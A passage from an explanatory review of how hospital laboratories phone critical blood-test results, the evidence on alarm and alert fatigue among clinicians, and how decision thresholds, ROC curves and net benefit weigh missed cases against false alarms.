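| Critical values | 2,722 | 5,723 | 30,400 |
| Share of tests | 1.1% | 0.66% | 0.96% |
| Largest sources | Haemoglobin 26%, potassium 24% | Blood oxygen 18%, potassium 18% | White cells 24%, platelets 18% |
| Lower limit for total white count | None | None | 1.5 |

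Arbiol-Roca and colleagues report a rate of 0.4% at Bellvitge, but they divide by a much larger number of tests, including many that have no critical limit. They also count repeated critical values for the same test in the same patient only once in 24 hours, which lowers the rate further.

Neither Siriraj nor Bellvitge had a lower limit for white cells, so neither produced alerts for leukopenia. Hangzhou had one, and white cells were its largest source of alerts. Some of those alerts were for counts above 50, and the hospital has a busy haematology ward, so another hospital that added the same limit might get fewer alerts from it. Siriraj's overall alert rate of about 1% still can't be used to plan for leukopenia alerts, because it doesn't include any.

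The choice of limit can greatly affect how many haemoglobin results trigger alerts. At Siriraj, where the limit was 70 grams per litre, 1.7% of haemoglobin tests were critical. At Bellvitge, where it was 50, 0.09% were, about one-nineteenth of the rate. The patients also differed. *The effect of laboratory critical value reporting on patient management*, the Siriraj study, points to Thailand's many people with thalassaemia, an inherited anaemia, and to the complicated cases that smaller hospitals refer to Siriraj. Emory's experience suggests that the limit accounts for a good part of the gap, since a smaller change in the limit there cut calls by more than four-fifths.

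At Bellvitge, about 0.9% of urgent tests gave a critical value, compared with 0.08% of routine ones. This is partly because urgent tests come from sicker people, and intensive care patients have theirs repeated often. The urgent list also included blood gases, which are critical unusually often.

### What clinicians did after the call

The Siriraj researchers read the patients' records to see what clinicians did within 30 minutes of each of 1,870 calls. For about 75% of the calls, the records showed only monitoring. For 17.5%, clinicians gave treatment, ordered further tests or did both. For the rest, the time was not recorded, the record was unavailable, or the patient had died or refused treatment.

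In the same study, many patients whose calls led only to "monitoring" in the first half-hour did receive treatment, which is a good reason not to dismiss three-quarters of the calls as wasted. For glucose, 182 of 193 calls fell into this monitoring group, but 146 of those 182 patients were treated, 78 of them more than 30 minutes after the call and 68 on the basis of a bedside glucose test. About four in five of the potassium patients in the monitoring group were treated later. Half an hour is a short time in which to find a doctor, obtain a drug and record the dose. A blood transfusion takes longer to arrange because the hospital has to match the blood to the patient, and 81.5% of the haemoglobin calls fell into the monitoring group.

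Monitoring can also be the right response. A nurse who hears that the woman with a count of 0.8 has almost no neutrophils may start taking her temperature every four hours and tell her to report a chill at once. This might save the woman's life, and the Siriraj categories would record it as monitoring.

Treatment after a call is weak evidence that the call helped. The 68 patients whose treatment followed a bedside glucose test might well have received it without the laboratory's call. To measure the effect of a call, researchers would need to compare patients like these with similar patients whose results the laboratory did not phone in.

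Some of the calls do look unnecessary. Siriraj's upper limit for magnesium was 4.7 milligrams per decilitre, but doctors treat pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, with magnesium and aim for a level between 5 and 9, so even a level in the target range triggered a call. Over 40% of the monitored patients with high magnesium had pre-eclampsia, and the researchers suggest a higher limit for the labour ward. They also suggest lowering the haemoglobin limit because many of their patients tolerate a low level, but this recommendation is less secure without outcomes for patients between the current and proposed limits.

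Siriraj's staff did not phone another 852 critical values. In 685 cases, the patient already had a critical value for the same test, and the hospital's rule was to phone only the first, except for glucose and potassium. The other 167 were autoverified, meaning that software released them under preset conditions without a technologist looking at them. These included 49 platelet results, for which the lower limit on the critical-value list was 10.

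### How much of the load is repeats

Repeat results can account for much of the work of phoning critical values. In 2010, staff at the Hangzhou hospital phoned every critical value, including repeats. *Analysis of Laboratory Repeat Critical Values at a Large Tertiary Teaching Hospital* reports 7,159 critical white cell results in 2,241 patients, an average of 3.19 each. Excluding each patient's first result, 4,918 of these (69%) were repeats. Across all 11 tests, repeats made up 52% of critical results.

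The 360 patients who had more than five critical white counts were 16% of those with any, but they produced 3,461 results, nearly half of the total. The haematology ward in Hangzhou already had a lowered platelet limit but no separate white cell limit, which the researchers give as the reason white cells topped the list.

Each call takes a technologist about four to six minutes for an inpatient and 11 to 14 for an outpatient, according to earlier surveys that the study cites. At the inpatient rate, the repeat white cell calls alone would have taken between 330 and 490 hours in the year, not counting the time of the nurses who answered. Outpatients had 19% of Hangzhou's critical values, but calls about them would have taken more than a third of the telephone time. However, the surveys were American, and Hangzhou's staff phone outpatients directly, which may be quicker than looking for their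 doctors.

Phoning only once per patient would be an easy way to cut this load, but the researchers argue against it. Among patients with one critical platelet count, 3.3% died, compared with 9.9% of those with four or more. This shows that patients with repeats are often very ill, but not that the repeat calls helped them, since the sickest patients stay longest and have the most tests, and the hospital had no group for whom staff phoned only once.

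A better argument in the study is that by the time of the next critical result, a different nurse and doctor may be looking after the patient, and they may not know about the first call. Half of the gaps between one critical white count and the next were longer than 68 hours. The researchers suggest that a laboratory could reasonably skip a repeat call within about eight hours, roughly one shift.

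Emory's chief quality officer, Nathan Spell, had a different worry about his hospital's rule. A young patient with leukaemia may tolerate a very low haemoglobin because it has been low for weeks. The same level a day after surgery may mean internal bleeding, and a further fall means that what the doctors did after the first call hasn't worked. Spell thought phoning every time was probably best, but told Lusky that he was "willing to be proven wrong". Emory was reviewing patients' charts to find out.

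### Fewer calls from the same limit

Laboratories have since mostly moved in the opposite direction from Spell. Under the University of Chicago's earlier *critical value list*, staff phoned again about an outpatient's low white count if it was still critical after 48 hours. For inpatients, they phoned again only when a count had left the critical range and then returned to it. In May 2022, after consulting its cancer specialists, the laboratory lengthened the outpatient interval to 14 days for white cells and neutrophils and seven days for platelets (Gurbuxani and Newton, 2022, *Hematology Critical Value Revision*). Since 2 September 2026, the interval has been 30 days for both inpatients and outpatients. Gurbuxani, Newton and Brewer (2026), in *Hematology Critical Value Changes*, explain that the change aims to reduce calls about patients whose counts stay low and whose doctors are already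 treating them.

If Chicago's patients resemble Hangzhou's, the number of repeat calls suppressed depends heavily on the length of the interval. A 24-hour interval would suppress fewer than half of the repeat white cell calls, while a 14-day interval would be longer than nine in ten of the gaps between critical results.

Chemotherapy often follows a three-week cycle, and counts are often lowest around the middle. Suppose the woman from the earlier example has a total of 0.8 on day 10, 0.4 on day 13 and 2.4 on day 17. After her second dose, she has 0.7 on day 31 and 0.3 on day 34. The table shows the results of different repeat rules with a limit of 1.0, assuming that a normal result resets the repeat period only if that is part of the rule.

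| Rule for phoning again | Days on which staff phone |
|---|---|
| Every critical result | 10, 13, 31, 34 |
| After 48 hours | 10, 13, 31, 34 |
| After leaving and re-entering the critical range | 10, 31 |
| After 7 days | 10, 31 |
| After 14 days | 10, 31 |
| After 30 days | 10 |

With the 30-day interval, nobody phones about her second cycle, when her count is lower than at the first call. Her oncologist probably expects the drop and checks the results. A patient is more likely to come to harm if she has changed doctors since the first call, or if her second drop in count has a new cause, such as a reaction to an antibiotic. Chicago's staff still phone every haematocrit below 15% and every platelet count below 5, whatever the interval. Gurbuxani and colleagues mention no such threshold for white cells.

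Any interval of seven days or more misses the fall from 0.8 to 0.4 on day 13. Yale New Haven Hospital uses five days for white counts, and it would also miss the fall if it applied the same limit. A rule that responds to change would catch it. Synnovis asks its staff to phone a neutrophil count of 0.5 or below if it is the patient's first or differs significantly from earlier ones, but the technologist has to decide what counts as significant. University of Colorado Hospital's *Critical Laboratory Values List* (2019) has a more exact rule for platelets. A count between 25 and 49 is not normally critical there, but it becomes critical if the count was above 100 within the previous 36 hours. The list has a similar rule for haemoglobin but none for white cells.

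#### Leaving out patients whose doctors already know

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, lets its cancer doctors turn off some critical-value calls. Its notice *New CBC Orderable for Outpatient Oncology* (2021) describes a version of the standard blood count that never triggers a call for a high or low white count, a low absolute neutrophil count (ANC), or blasts, the immature cells that can indicate leukaemia. Other alerts, such as those for platelets, still work. Only outpatient cancer clinics may order it, for patients whose white cell problems the doctor can anticipate. The notice warns against using it for anyone without a known abnormality.

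This depends on a doctor choosing the right item from a menu. If a clinic orders the restricted test for everyone out of habit, there will be no call about a patient in remission whose count collapses unexpectedly or whose blasts are the first sign of a relapse. An advantage of the design is that the person who turns off the alert knows the patient.

Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York programmed its exceptions into the laboratory's computer instead. Technologists had been checking each flagged result by hand to see whether it met the hospital's conditions for a call, such as a white count of 0.5 or below in a new patient. *Decreasing False Critical Value Alerts for Platelets, WBC, and Hgb*, by McCash, Gendron and colleagues, reports that over 28 days the number of results waiting for a technologist fell 93%, from 2,853 to 202. At the team's assumed five minutes per result,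 this saved about 55 hours of work a week.

McCash's conference abstract, *Decreasing False Critical Value Alerts by Using a Rules Based Approach* (2020), shows that the change saved work in the laboratory. Doctors were already spared those 2,651 calls because technologists had been filtering them out. The abstract reports that the software missed no critical values, but it defines a critical value as one that met the hospital's existing conditions. The result therefore shows that the software copied the technologists correctly, but is little evidence of whether the conditions were safe. For example, an established patient whose white count drops to 0.4 for the first time, months after treatment, is not "new", so the doctor would get no call.

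#### Recent Canadian and American revisions

Two Canadian health authorities have said they considered the number of calls when changing their critical-value lists. On Vancouver Island, *Critical Values for Hematology Laboratory Parameters* (Meunier, 2024) set the lower limit at 0.6 for both the total white count and neutrophils, and ended calls about consecutive critical results within seven days. Because the two limits are equal, the limit for the total count identifies no additional patients, though it may let staff phone sooner. Under the seven-day rule, a patient with a neutrophil count of 0.5 on Monday and 0.05 on Thursday would prompt only one call, on Monday.

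In southern Manitoba, a notice by Burnham (2025) announced new limits for white cells, haemoglobin and platelets from December 2025, to reduce calls and ease "fatigue at both ends". As at Emory, the patients at risk from such a change are those whose results fall between the old limit and the new one. Neither authority's notice includes an estimate of how many calls would stop or a plan to follow these patients.

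A hospital can also take a test off the list. In February 2026, UCHealth's *System-Wide Laboratory Critical Value Standardization* removed the ANC and adult blasts as critical values at every site to make the sites consistent, so the neutrophil limit of 1.0 on the 2019 Colorado list no longer applies. The notice describes the removed values as generally rare exceptions at individual sites. It does not list any change to the total white count. A patient taking clozapine with a total white count of 3.5 and an ANC of 0.175 would no longer prompt a call.

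## What do frequent alerts do to the people who receive them?

Laboratories that cut their calls, as Emory did, usually hope that clinicians will respond better to the rest. Whether that happens depends on why clinicians were slow to respond. Fewer calls should help a nurse who was slow because she had too much to do. If she was ignoring only the calls that needed no action, fewer calls will save her some time but won't make her patients safer.

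Alarm fatigue means responding more slowly or less often to alerts after exposure to many that needed no action. Some definitions also include a cause, such as desensitisation (a dulling of the response through repetition) in *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management*. The evidence for desensitisation is mixed, so it is safer to leave the cause out of the definition.

An accurate alert may still need no action. A loose sensor can cause a false alarm by making a healthy baby's oxygen look low, but a baby's oxygen may also really dip for five seconds and recover before anyone can cross the room. A laboratory may also phone about an accurate low count that the oncologist already expected.

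### Three explanations for a falling response

Suppose a nurse on a cancer ward used to act at once on every call about a low white count, but now often finishes what she is doing first. She may distrust the calls because she has learned that most come to nothing, and so treat them all as unimportant, including the rare one about a patient going into septic shock. Or she may be overloaded, taking every call seriously but having six other patients and no time. She may also be dismissing the call correctly, because she asks who the patient is, remembers that his count always drops at this stage and that he has no fever, and rightly decides that he can wait, though she would still run if the call were about someone else.

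A nurse who receives frequent alerts may respond promptly to fewer of them because she distrusts them, because she is overloaded, or because she correctly dismisses those that need no action. Only the first two endanger patients, but a hospital's statistics show the same drop in prompt responses in all three cases. If the alerts change, the effect on her response to real emergencies should depend on the cause.

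| Why she responds less | Half as many alerts, equally accurate | Same number of alerts, more of them right |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust | Little change | Improves, perhaps slowly, as she learns to trust them |
| Overload | Improves | Little change, or gets worse, because real emergencies take more time |
| Correct dismissal | No change, because it was already good | No change, though she responds to more alerts overall |

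When a laboratory lowers the white count below which it phones nurses, it usually makes fewer calls, and a larger share of them are about patients in danger. If nurses then respond faster to emergencies, they could have been slower before either because they distrusted the calls or because they got too many. Researchers also have to look at the emergencies separately, because the overall response rate would rise even if the nurses treated every patient exactly as before.

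### Experiments with false alarms

Psychologists call the loss of response after false alarms the "cry wolf" effect. Shlomo Breznitz, who published a book about the effect in 1984, warned volunteers that they would receive an electric shock and then canceled the shock. They were less afraid the next time he warned them.

People may fear an alarm less and still act on it. In 1995, James Bliss and colleagues measured how people act by giving students a demanding computer task and interrupting it with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, which psychologists call probability matching. The others responded to nearly all of the alarms or nearly none. Probability matching is dangerous when people can't tell true alarms from false ones, because someone who answers a quarter of the alarms at random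 will miss about three-quarters of the emergencies.

Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley (2007) had 32 students do a tracking task while an automated system helped them watch for faults. A system prone to false alarms hurt the students' performance more than one prone to missing faults. It made them less responsive to its alarms and less willing to rely on it when it was silent.

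These experiments are good evidence that distrust exists, since the students' response depended on how often the alarm was right. But the students had little information besides the alarm, and professionals often have much more. In 2009 Wickens and colleagues examined 495 alerts that had warned American air traffic controllers of two aircraft getting too close. About 45% of the alerts were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they were ignoring true alerts or responding more slowly. Often the controllers had seen the problem on their screens and redirected an aircraft before the alert. This looks like correct dismissal, which was possible because the controllers had another source of information.

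### Nurses and bedside monitors

Hospital monitors sound so often that they are a good place to study alarm fatigue. In a study published in 2015, Christopher Bonafide and colleagues at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours. They judged that 87% of the alarms about patients' vital signs in intensive care, and 99% of those on an ordinary ward, needed no action. The more of these unnecessary alarms a child had had in the previous two hours, the longer nurses took to respond to that child's next one. The nurses may have come to distrust the alarms, or they may have correctly reasoned that after so many unnecessary alarms, the next would probably be unnecessary too.

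Bonafide's team later filmed 38 nurses caring for 100 children. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports that almost all of the 11,745 alarms were valid, but only 50 were critical. The median response time was about ten minutes for all alarms, while the average for critical ones was about a minute. The nurses evidently recognized many of the emergencies, although 50 is a small sample and an average of one minute could include a few dangerously slow responses.

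Some of the team's other results suggest that overload matters too. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue*, nurses responded faster early in a shift and when they had only one patient. They were also faster if they had previously responded to an alarm that needed intervention, as one would expect if nurses adjust their trust in alarms according to experience, rightly or wrongly.

Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, studied how nurses decide which alarms to respond to. They filmed the private rooms of ten premature babies in a Dutch intensive care unit for 2,369 hours, choosing babies who were likely to set off many alarms. When the nurse was outside the room, she came in within 90 seconds for only 26% of critical alarms. But half of the low-oxygen alarms lasted ten seconds or less,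 and every nurse carried a handheld device that displayed the alarms, so she often had reason to think the problem was over.

The Dutch nurses responded selectively. The odds of a response were 47% higher for a slow heartbeat than for low oxygen, and increased by 15% for every extra 20 seconds that an alarm lasted. Nurses came more quickly for unstable babies and more slowly for babies with chronic illnesses. In a questionnaire, they generally did not feel that they received more alarms than they could handle. These findings are more consistent with nurses correctly dismissing alarms than with distrust or overload, though they don't prove that every skipped alarm was harmless.

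*Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) measured how response times changed with the number of alarms, using 396,011 monitor alarms recorded at three Swedish emergency departments. At the urban and academic hospitals, an alarm sounded every 30 seconds on average. The median time to confirm an alarm was 11 seconds if it was high-severity and 132 seconds if it was low-severity. This time increased by one second for every 128 additional alarms an hour for high-severity alarms, and for every 4.8 additional alarms an hour for low-severity ones.

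If those relationships hold across the whole range, an increase from zero to 120 alarms an hour would add about one second to the response time for a severe alarm and 25 seconds for a mild one. The staff seem to have sensibly let the less urgent alarms wait. However, the study's main measure can't show how well they helped patients, since staff can confirm an alarm without helping the patient.

Other monitor studies are less reassuring. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found that 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable devices reported mainly negative effects. In some cases, researchers or staff had disabled or avoided the alarms because nurses had previously been unable to cope with them. Correctly dismissing unneeded alerts can't explain this, because turning off an alarm also removes the alerts that deserve a response.

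Nurses need time and information to dismiss alarms correctly, and both may be scarce in poorer hospitals. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* counted 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit with limited resources, and 87% of them lasted 30 seconds or less. A nurse caring for many babies could reach few of them before their alarms stopped. If she has no handheld display like those in the Dutch unit, she also can't check from a distance whether a baby has recovered.

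### Reminders on a screen

Electronic health records store every response to an alert, so researchers can study far more alerts than they could on video. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. These alerts went to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York City. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

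Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept a reminder, which is evidence against the simplest form of overload. But the acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per appointment. It was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

A 30% drop in the acceptance rate with each added reminder can reduce the number of reminders a doctor accepts only slightly. Suppose a doctor who gets three reminders per appointment accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per appointment. At four reminders, the rate would be 14%, or 0.56 per appointment, and at five it would be 9.8%, or 0.49. The doctor may be overloaded, with time to act on only about one reminder every two appointments, or may be right to dismiss the extra reminders because they are useless. The acceptance rate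 would be about the same in both cases.

Rejections of repeated reminders are also ambiguous evidence of fatigue. Clinicians who had rejected the first reminder for a patient rejected later ones for that patient 88% of the time, compared with 52% when they had accepted the first. A patient who refused a vaccine in October may well refuse it again in November, so a doctor who dismisses the second reminder is probably not fatigued.

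Ancker and colleagues also looked for desensitisation by following six new reminders from the month they first appeared. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for people over 65, probably because many patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitisation. In an earlier study the team cites, doctors' response rate to an alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

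Better evidence of harm comes from another study they cite, about warnings for patients on the blood thinner warfarin. Expert reviewers read the charts and decided which warnings doctors had been wrong to dismiss. The only factor associated with these mistakes was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. The study was small, but it measured bad decisions directly, which most studies of alerts don't do.

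### Why an override rate does not show fatigue

A clinician overrides an alert by dismissing it without doing what it recommends. The override rate counts both good and bad decisions, although hospitals often treat a high rate as a sign of alarm fatigue. If nine out of ten alerts are wrong, a doctor who makes no mistakes would override 90% of them.

A falling override rate can be equally misleading. Ancker and colleagues note that pharmacists' override rate at one children's hospital fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant drug warnings. The rate could have fallen this much even if the pharmacists paid no more attention to the remaining warnings. If they had been overriding 930 of every 1,000 warnings and the hospital removed 500 that they always overrode, they would now override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%, without changing any of their decisions.

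Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews of electronic alerts to see how researchers measure fatigue. Only one review had a working definition, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Most of this literature therefore can't distinguish overrides caused by fatigue from those based on good judgment.

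Ray and colleagues suggest comparing override rates across types of alert. A doctor who has stopped reading alerts should override important and trivial ones at similar rates. In one study they discuss, override rates varied a lot between types, and drug interaction warnings had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate overall. Doctors may have underestimated drug interactions specifically, perhaps because the warnings were badly designed. In that case, a hospital that responded by sending fewer of these warnings could make things worse.

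Researchers have proposed measuring alarm fatigue as a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses, compared with an earlier baseline and after accounting for other influences. They acknowledge that nobody has yet validated this measure. To apply it to calls about low white blood cell counts, a hospital would first have to define an appropriate response, such as taking the patient's temperature within 15 minutes, and then track how often nurses did this over months or years.

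This approach seems right, but it misses people who never trusted an alert, because they have no good baseline from which to decline. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, one clinician said that "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". A hospital using the proposed measure would find no fatigue in that clinician, even though the alerts were doing no good.

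### Tired doctors and an accurate tool

People may also stop using a system that is nearly always right. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a prospective trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, of SHAKED, a program that uses several large language models to advise emergency doctors. The four-week trial followed 1,138 patients in two parallel units of a busy emergency department, only one of which had the program. Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate.

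Doctors' use of SHAKED nevertheless fell from 68% to 30% over the study period. The odds of a doctor opening the program were 28% lower for every additional hour on shift. At that rate, a doctor with a 50% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have a 21% chance after four hours and a 7% chance after eight.

Distrust is an unlikely explanation, given how accurate the program was. Tiredness or workload could explain the decline within a shift. The decline over four weeks may have a different cause, such as the novelty wearing off or doctors deciding that the program didn't save them time. Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units. The odds of doctors using the program were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so they seem to have kept it for the cases where they found it most useful.

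The trial of SHAKED suggests that making an alert more accurate may not be enough to keep people responding at the end of a long shift. It doesn't show that tired doctors ignore alerts, because doctors have to open SHAKED themselves, whereas alerts arrive unprompted.

### Do laboratory phone calls have the same effect?

A phone call is harder to ignore than a message on a screen because it interrupts the nurse, a person is waiting on the other end, and she usually has to read the result back. The read-back confirms that she heard the number but doesn't ensure that she will act on it. If she has alarm fatigue, it will probably show only after she hangs up, in how long she takes to find a doctor or check on the patient.

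Even the read-back is not required everywhere. In *Baseline assessment of staff perception of critical value practices in government hospitals*, a survey of laboratory staff in Kuwait, 79% said their laboratory required one, but this ranged from 36% at one hospital to 92% at another. A third of the staff also said their hospital used wireless technologies to report critical values. A text message that requires no reply is more like a screen alert than a phone call.

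Calls are also much rarer than monitor alarms. In *Clinicians’ perspectives and practices on critical outcomes and their expectations*, Akşit, Zeytinli Aksit and colleagues (2025) counted 4,899 critical values in six months at a large Turkish teaching hospital, or about 27 a day for the whole hospital. An emergency department with a monitor alarm every 30 seconds has 2,880 a day. Calls are probably also worth acting on more often. Clinicians at Siriraj treated many of the patients they were phoned about, whereas fewer than 1% of the alarms in Bonafide's 2017 study were critical.

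But the burden of alerts depends on how disruptive each one is, as well as how many there are. *The Burden of a Highly Targeted Alert* describes how counting an alert's appearances can hide the harm done by a very disruptive one. A call that lasts several minutes takes far more of a nurse's time than a monitor alarm that she silences in passing. Calls also cluster on certain wards. If half of Hangzhou's 7,159 critical white cell counts in 2010 came from its haematology ward, the staff there would have had about ten such calls a day, most of them about patients they already knew had low counts.

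Clinicians seem to value the calls. Akşit and colleagues surveyed 321 doctors at two Turkish hospitals, and 98% considered critical-value notification necessary. Only 4% thought white cell counts did not need it, and 3% said the same of the ANC, compared with 22% for phosphorus. Most doctors (86%) also wanted to be notified again when a patient's result was still critical, although the larger hospital's laboratory does not require its staff to repeat such notifications. These answers suggest that most of the doctors did not feel overwhelmed by notifications.

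Of the doctors who wanted notifications, 45% preferred a text message, 40% wanted both a message and a call, and only 11% chose a call alone. Akşit and colleagues attribute the low interest in calls alone mainly to lack of time and the need for a written record. Doctors may therefore object more to being interrupted than to receiving the information.

However, opinions are weak evidence about behaviour. A doctor can believe that the calls are necessary and still respond slowly to the fifth one of the night. The doctors also volunteered for the survey, and 17.5% of them had never received a critical-value notification from the biochemistry laboratory. Akşit and colleagues asked the others how many they received in a month but did not report the answers, so readers cannot tell whether doctors who received more calls valued them less.

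The Siriraj researchers recorded what clinicians did after a call but did not compare clinicians who received many calls with those who received few. Burnham's "fatigue at both ends" is a plausible reason for cutting calls in Manitoba, but most of the evidence for it comes from monitors and screens.

Laboratories already log the time of each call, so they could use their records to test whether frequent calls delay treatment. Emory's revision would have been a good opportunity, since it cut calls by more than half but kept them for white counts below 2.0. Emory could have measured how quickly patients with such a count and a fever got antibiotics before and after the change, and compared them with patients at a similar hospital that made no such change. If treatment had become faster only at Emory, distrust or overload had probably been delaying it. If the time to antibiotics had stayed the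 same, the revision would still have saved technologists' time, but Emory would have had little reason to think that the old calls were putting these patients at risk.

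## How should missed cases be weighed against false alarms?

Emory's medical committee accepted a lower limit for white cells but refused one for potassium. In each case it was deciding how many unnecessary calls were worth making to avoid missing one patient. A committee can settle this by discussion, but whoever programs an automated screener has to express the decision as a number, because the device will apply one cut-off to everybody.

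In an invented example, a portable device screens 1,000 people a week across a remote region, and five of them have severe leukopenia, defined here as an ANC below 0.5. The operator can choose between two cut-offs for the device's reading. Setting A has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. Setting B flags only lower readings, which reduces sensitivity to 80% but raises specificity to 99.5%.

### What share of the alerts are right?

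The prevalence is the share of screened people who have the condition, here 0.5%. True alerts, as a share of everyone screened, equal the sensitivity times the prevalence. False alerts equal (1 − specificity) times (1 − prevalence). PPV is the true alerts divided by all the alerts:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

For setting A, this is 0.00475 ÷ (0.00475 + 0.04975), or about 9%. The table contains fractions of a person because it gives weekly averages.

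| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 4.75 | 4 |
| Missed cases | 0.25 | 1 |
| False alerts | 49.75 | 4.98 |
| PPV | 9% | 45% |

The formula is a form of Bayes' theorem, and it is easier to follow in odds. Before the test, the odds that a person has the condition are 5 to 995, or 1 to 199. An alert multiplies those odds by the sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), which is 19 for setting A and 160 for setting B. The odds after an alert are 19 to 199 for setting A and 160 to 199 for setting B. Most of the difference comes from the specificity, because raising it from 95% to 99.5% removes nine out of ten false alerts.

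The share of people the device classifies correctly does not help in choosing between settings A and B. It is 95% for A and 99.4% for B, but a device that never flagged anyone would score 99.5%. Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, compares two hypothetical tests that are each right about 87% of 1,200 people, 200 of whom are ill. One finds 140 of the ill people and raises 100 false alarms, while the other finds 80 and raises 40. Which test is better depends on what a miss and a false alarm each lead to.

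### When is an alert worth acting on?

Two American doctors, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, brought a rule for this into medicine in the 1970s and extended it in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation. Let B be the benefit of a true escalation, meaning how much better off a person with the condition is if escalated than if left alone. Let H be the harm of a false one, meaning how much worse off a person without the condition is if escalated. If the probability of the condition is p, escalating brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. It is worthwhile when the benefit is larger, which rearranges to:

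Escalate if p > H ÷ (H + B)

As an invented example, suppose that evacuation lowers the risk of death from 5% to 3% for someone with an ANC below 0.5, a benefit of two percentage points. Suppose also that the flight and hospital stay kill one in 2,000 of the people who did not need them, or 0.05 percentage points. One true escalation then does as much good as 40 false ones do harm, so the threshold for escalating is a 1 in 41 chance, or about 2.4%, that the patient's ANC is below 0.5. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* uses the term "exchange rate" for this kind of ratio between true and false alerts.

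The benefit of escalating a case is only what it adds to the care available on site, which may be much less than the harm of the disease. If a health worker can give the same antibiotics on site, evacuation adds little and the threshold for escalating rises. The threshold also rises if the harm of evacuation includes money, lost work, or an aircraft being away when somebody else needs it.

People's choices can also show how they weigh missed cases against false alarms. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, give the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. The odds at 20% are one to four, so he must consider a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A clinic could similarly ask its patients and staff what level of risk would justify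 an evacuation flight.

The threshold should be compared with the PPV of the extra alerts a setting produces, not with its overall PPV. Setting A flags the same nine people as setting B, many of whom have the condition, plus another 45.5 people with higher readings. Only 0.75 of those 45.5 have it, or 1.6%, which is below the 2.4% threshold. At an exchange rate of 40, the operator should therefore choose setting B. Setting A's overall PPV of 9% is above the threshold only because it averages the extra alerts with the nine that both settings produce.

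One limit of this rule is that the ratio of harm to benefit is typically subjective and varies from patient to patient, as Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) point out in *Decision curve analysis revisited*. An elderly man who dreads dying away from home may reasonably want a higher threshold than the mother of a small child. A doctor can ask both about their preferences, but a device with a fixed cut-off applies the same threshold to each.

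Another problem, which Djulbegovic and colleagues describe, is that the rule assumes the probability of the disease and the consequences of treating it are separate quantities. That holds if the disease is an ANC below 0.5 and the consequence is death. It fails if a screener predicts death itself, because the risk of death would then be counted twice. In that case, they calculate the threshold by dividing the harm of treatment by the proportion of bad outcomes that treatment prevents. Evacuation prevents 40% of deaths in the example, so the threshold would be a 0.05% ÷ 0.4 = 0.125% risk of death without evacuation, or one in 800. Using 2.4% as the cut-off for predicted risk of death would therefore leave behind many people who should be evacuated.

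### The ROC curve and net benefit

Settings A and B are two of many possible cut-offs. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a tool that began with radar, shows all of them at once by plotting sensitivity against the share of healthy people whom the test flags. The curve is steep at first, when loosening the cut-off finds many cases for few false alarms, and then flattens. Metz (1978), in *Basic Principles of ROC Analysis*, used average net benefit to find the best compromise on the curve. Rousson and Zumbrunn give the condition that the best point must satisfy:

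Slope of the ROC curve = [(1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence] × (H ÷ B)

In the example, this is 199 ÷ 40, or about 5. Moving from setting B to setting A raises sensitivity by 15 percentage points and lowers specificity by 4.5 points, a slope of 3.3. Because this slope is below 5, the move is not worthwhile, which agrees with the earlier result.

Researchers often choose a cut-off by maximising the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The index is 0.90 for setting A and 0.795 for setting B, so it favours setting A. Maximising it means choosing the point where the slope of the ROC curve is 1. With five cases per 1,000 people, that implies accepting up to 199 false escalations to catch one more true case. Someone might defend that ratio, but it follows from the prevalence alone and doesn't account for how a flight affects a healthy person.

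Net benefit puts true and false alerts on one scale. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced it for evaluating prediction models in *Decision curve analysis*, although Rousson and Zumbrunn trace the underlying idea to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. With n people screened and a threshold probability t:

Net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

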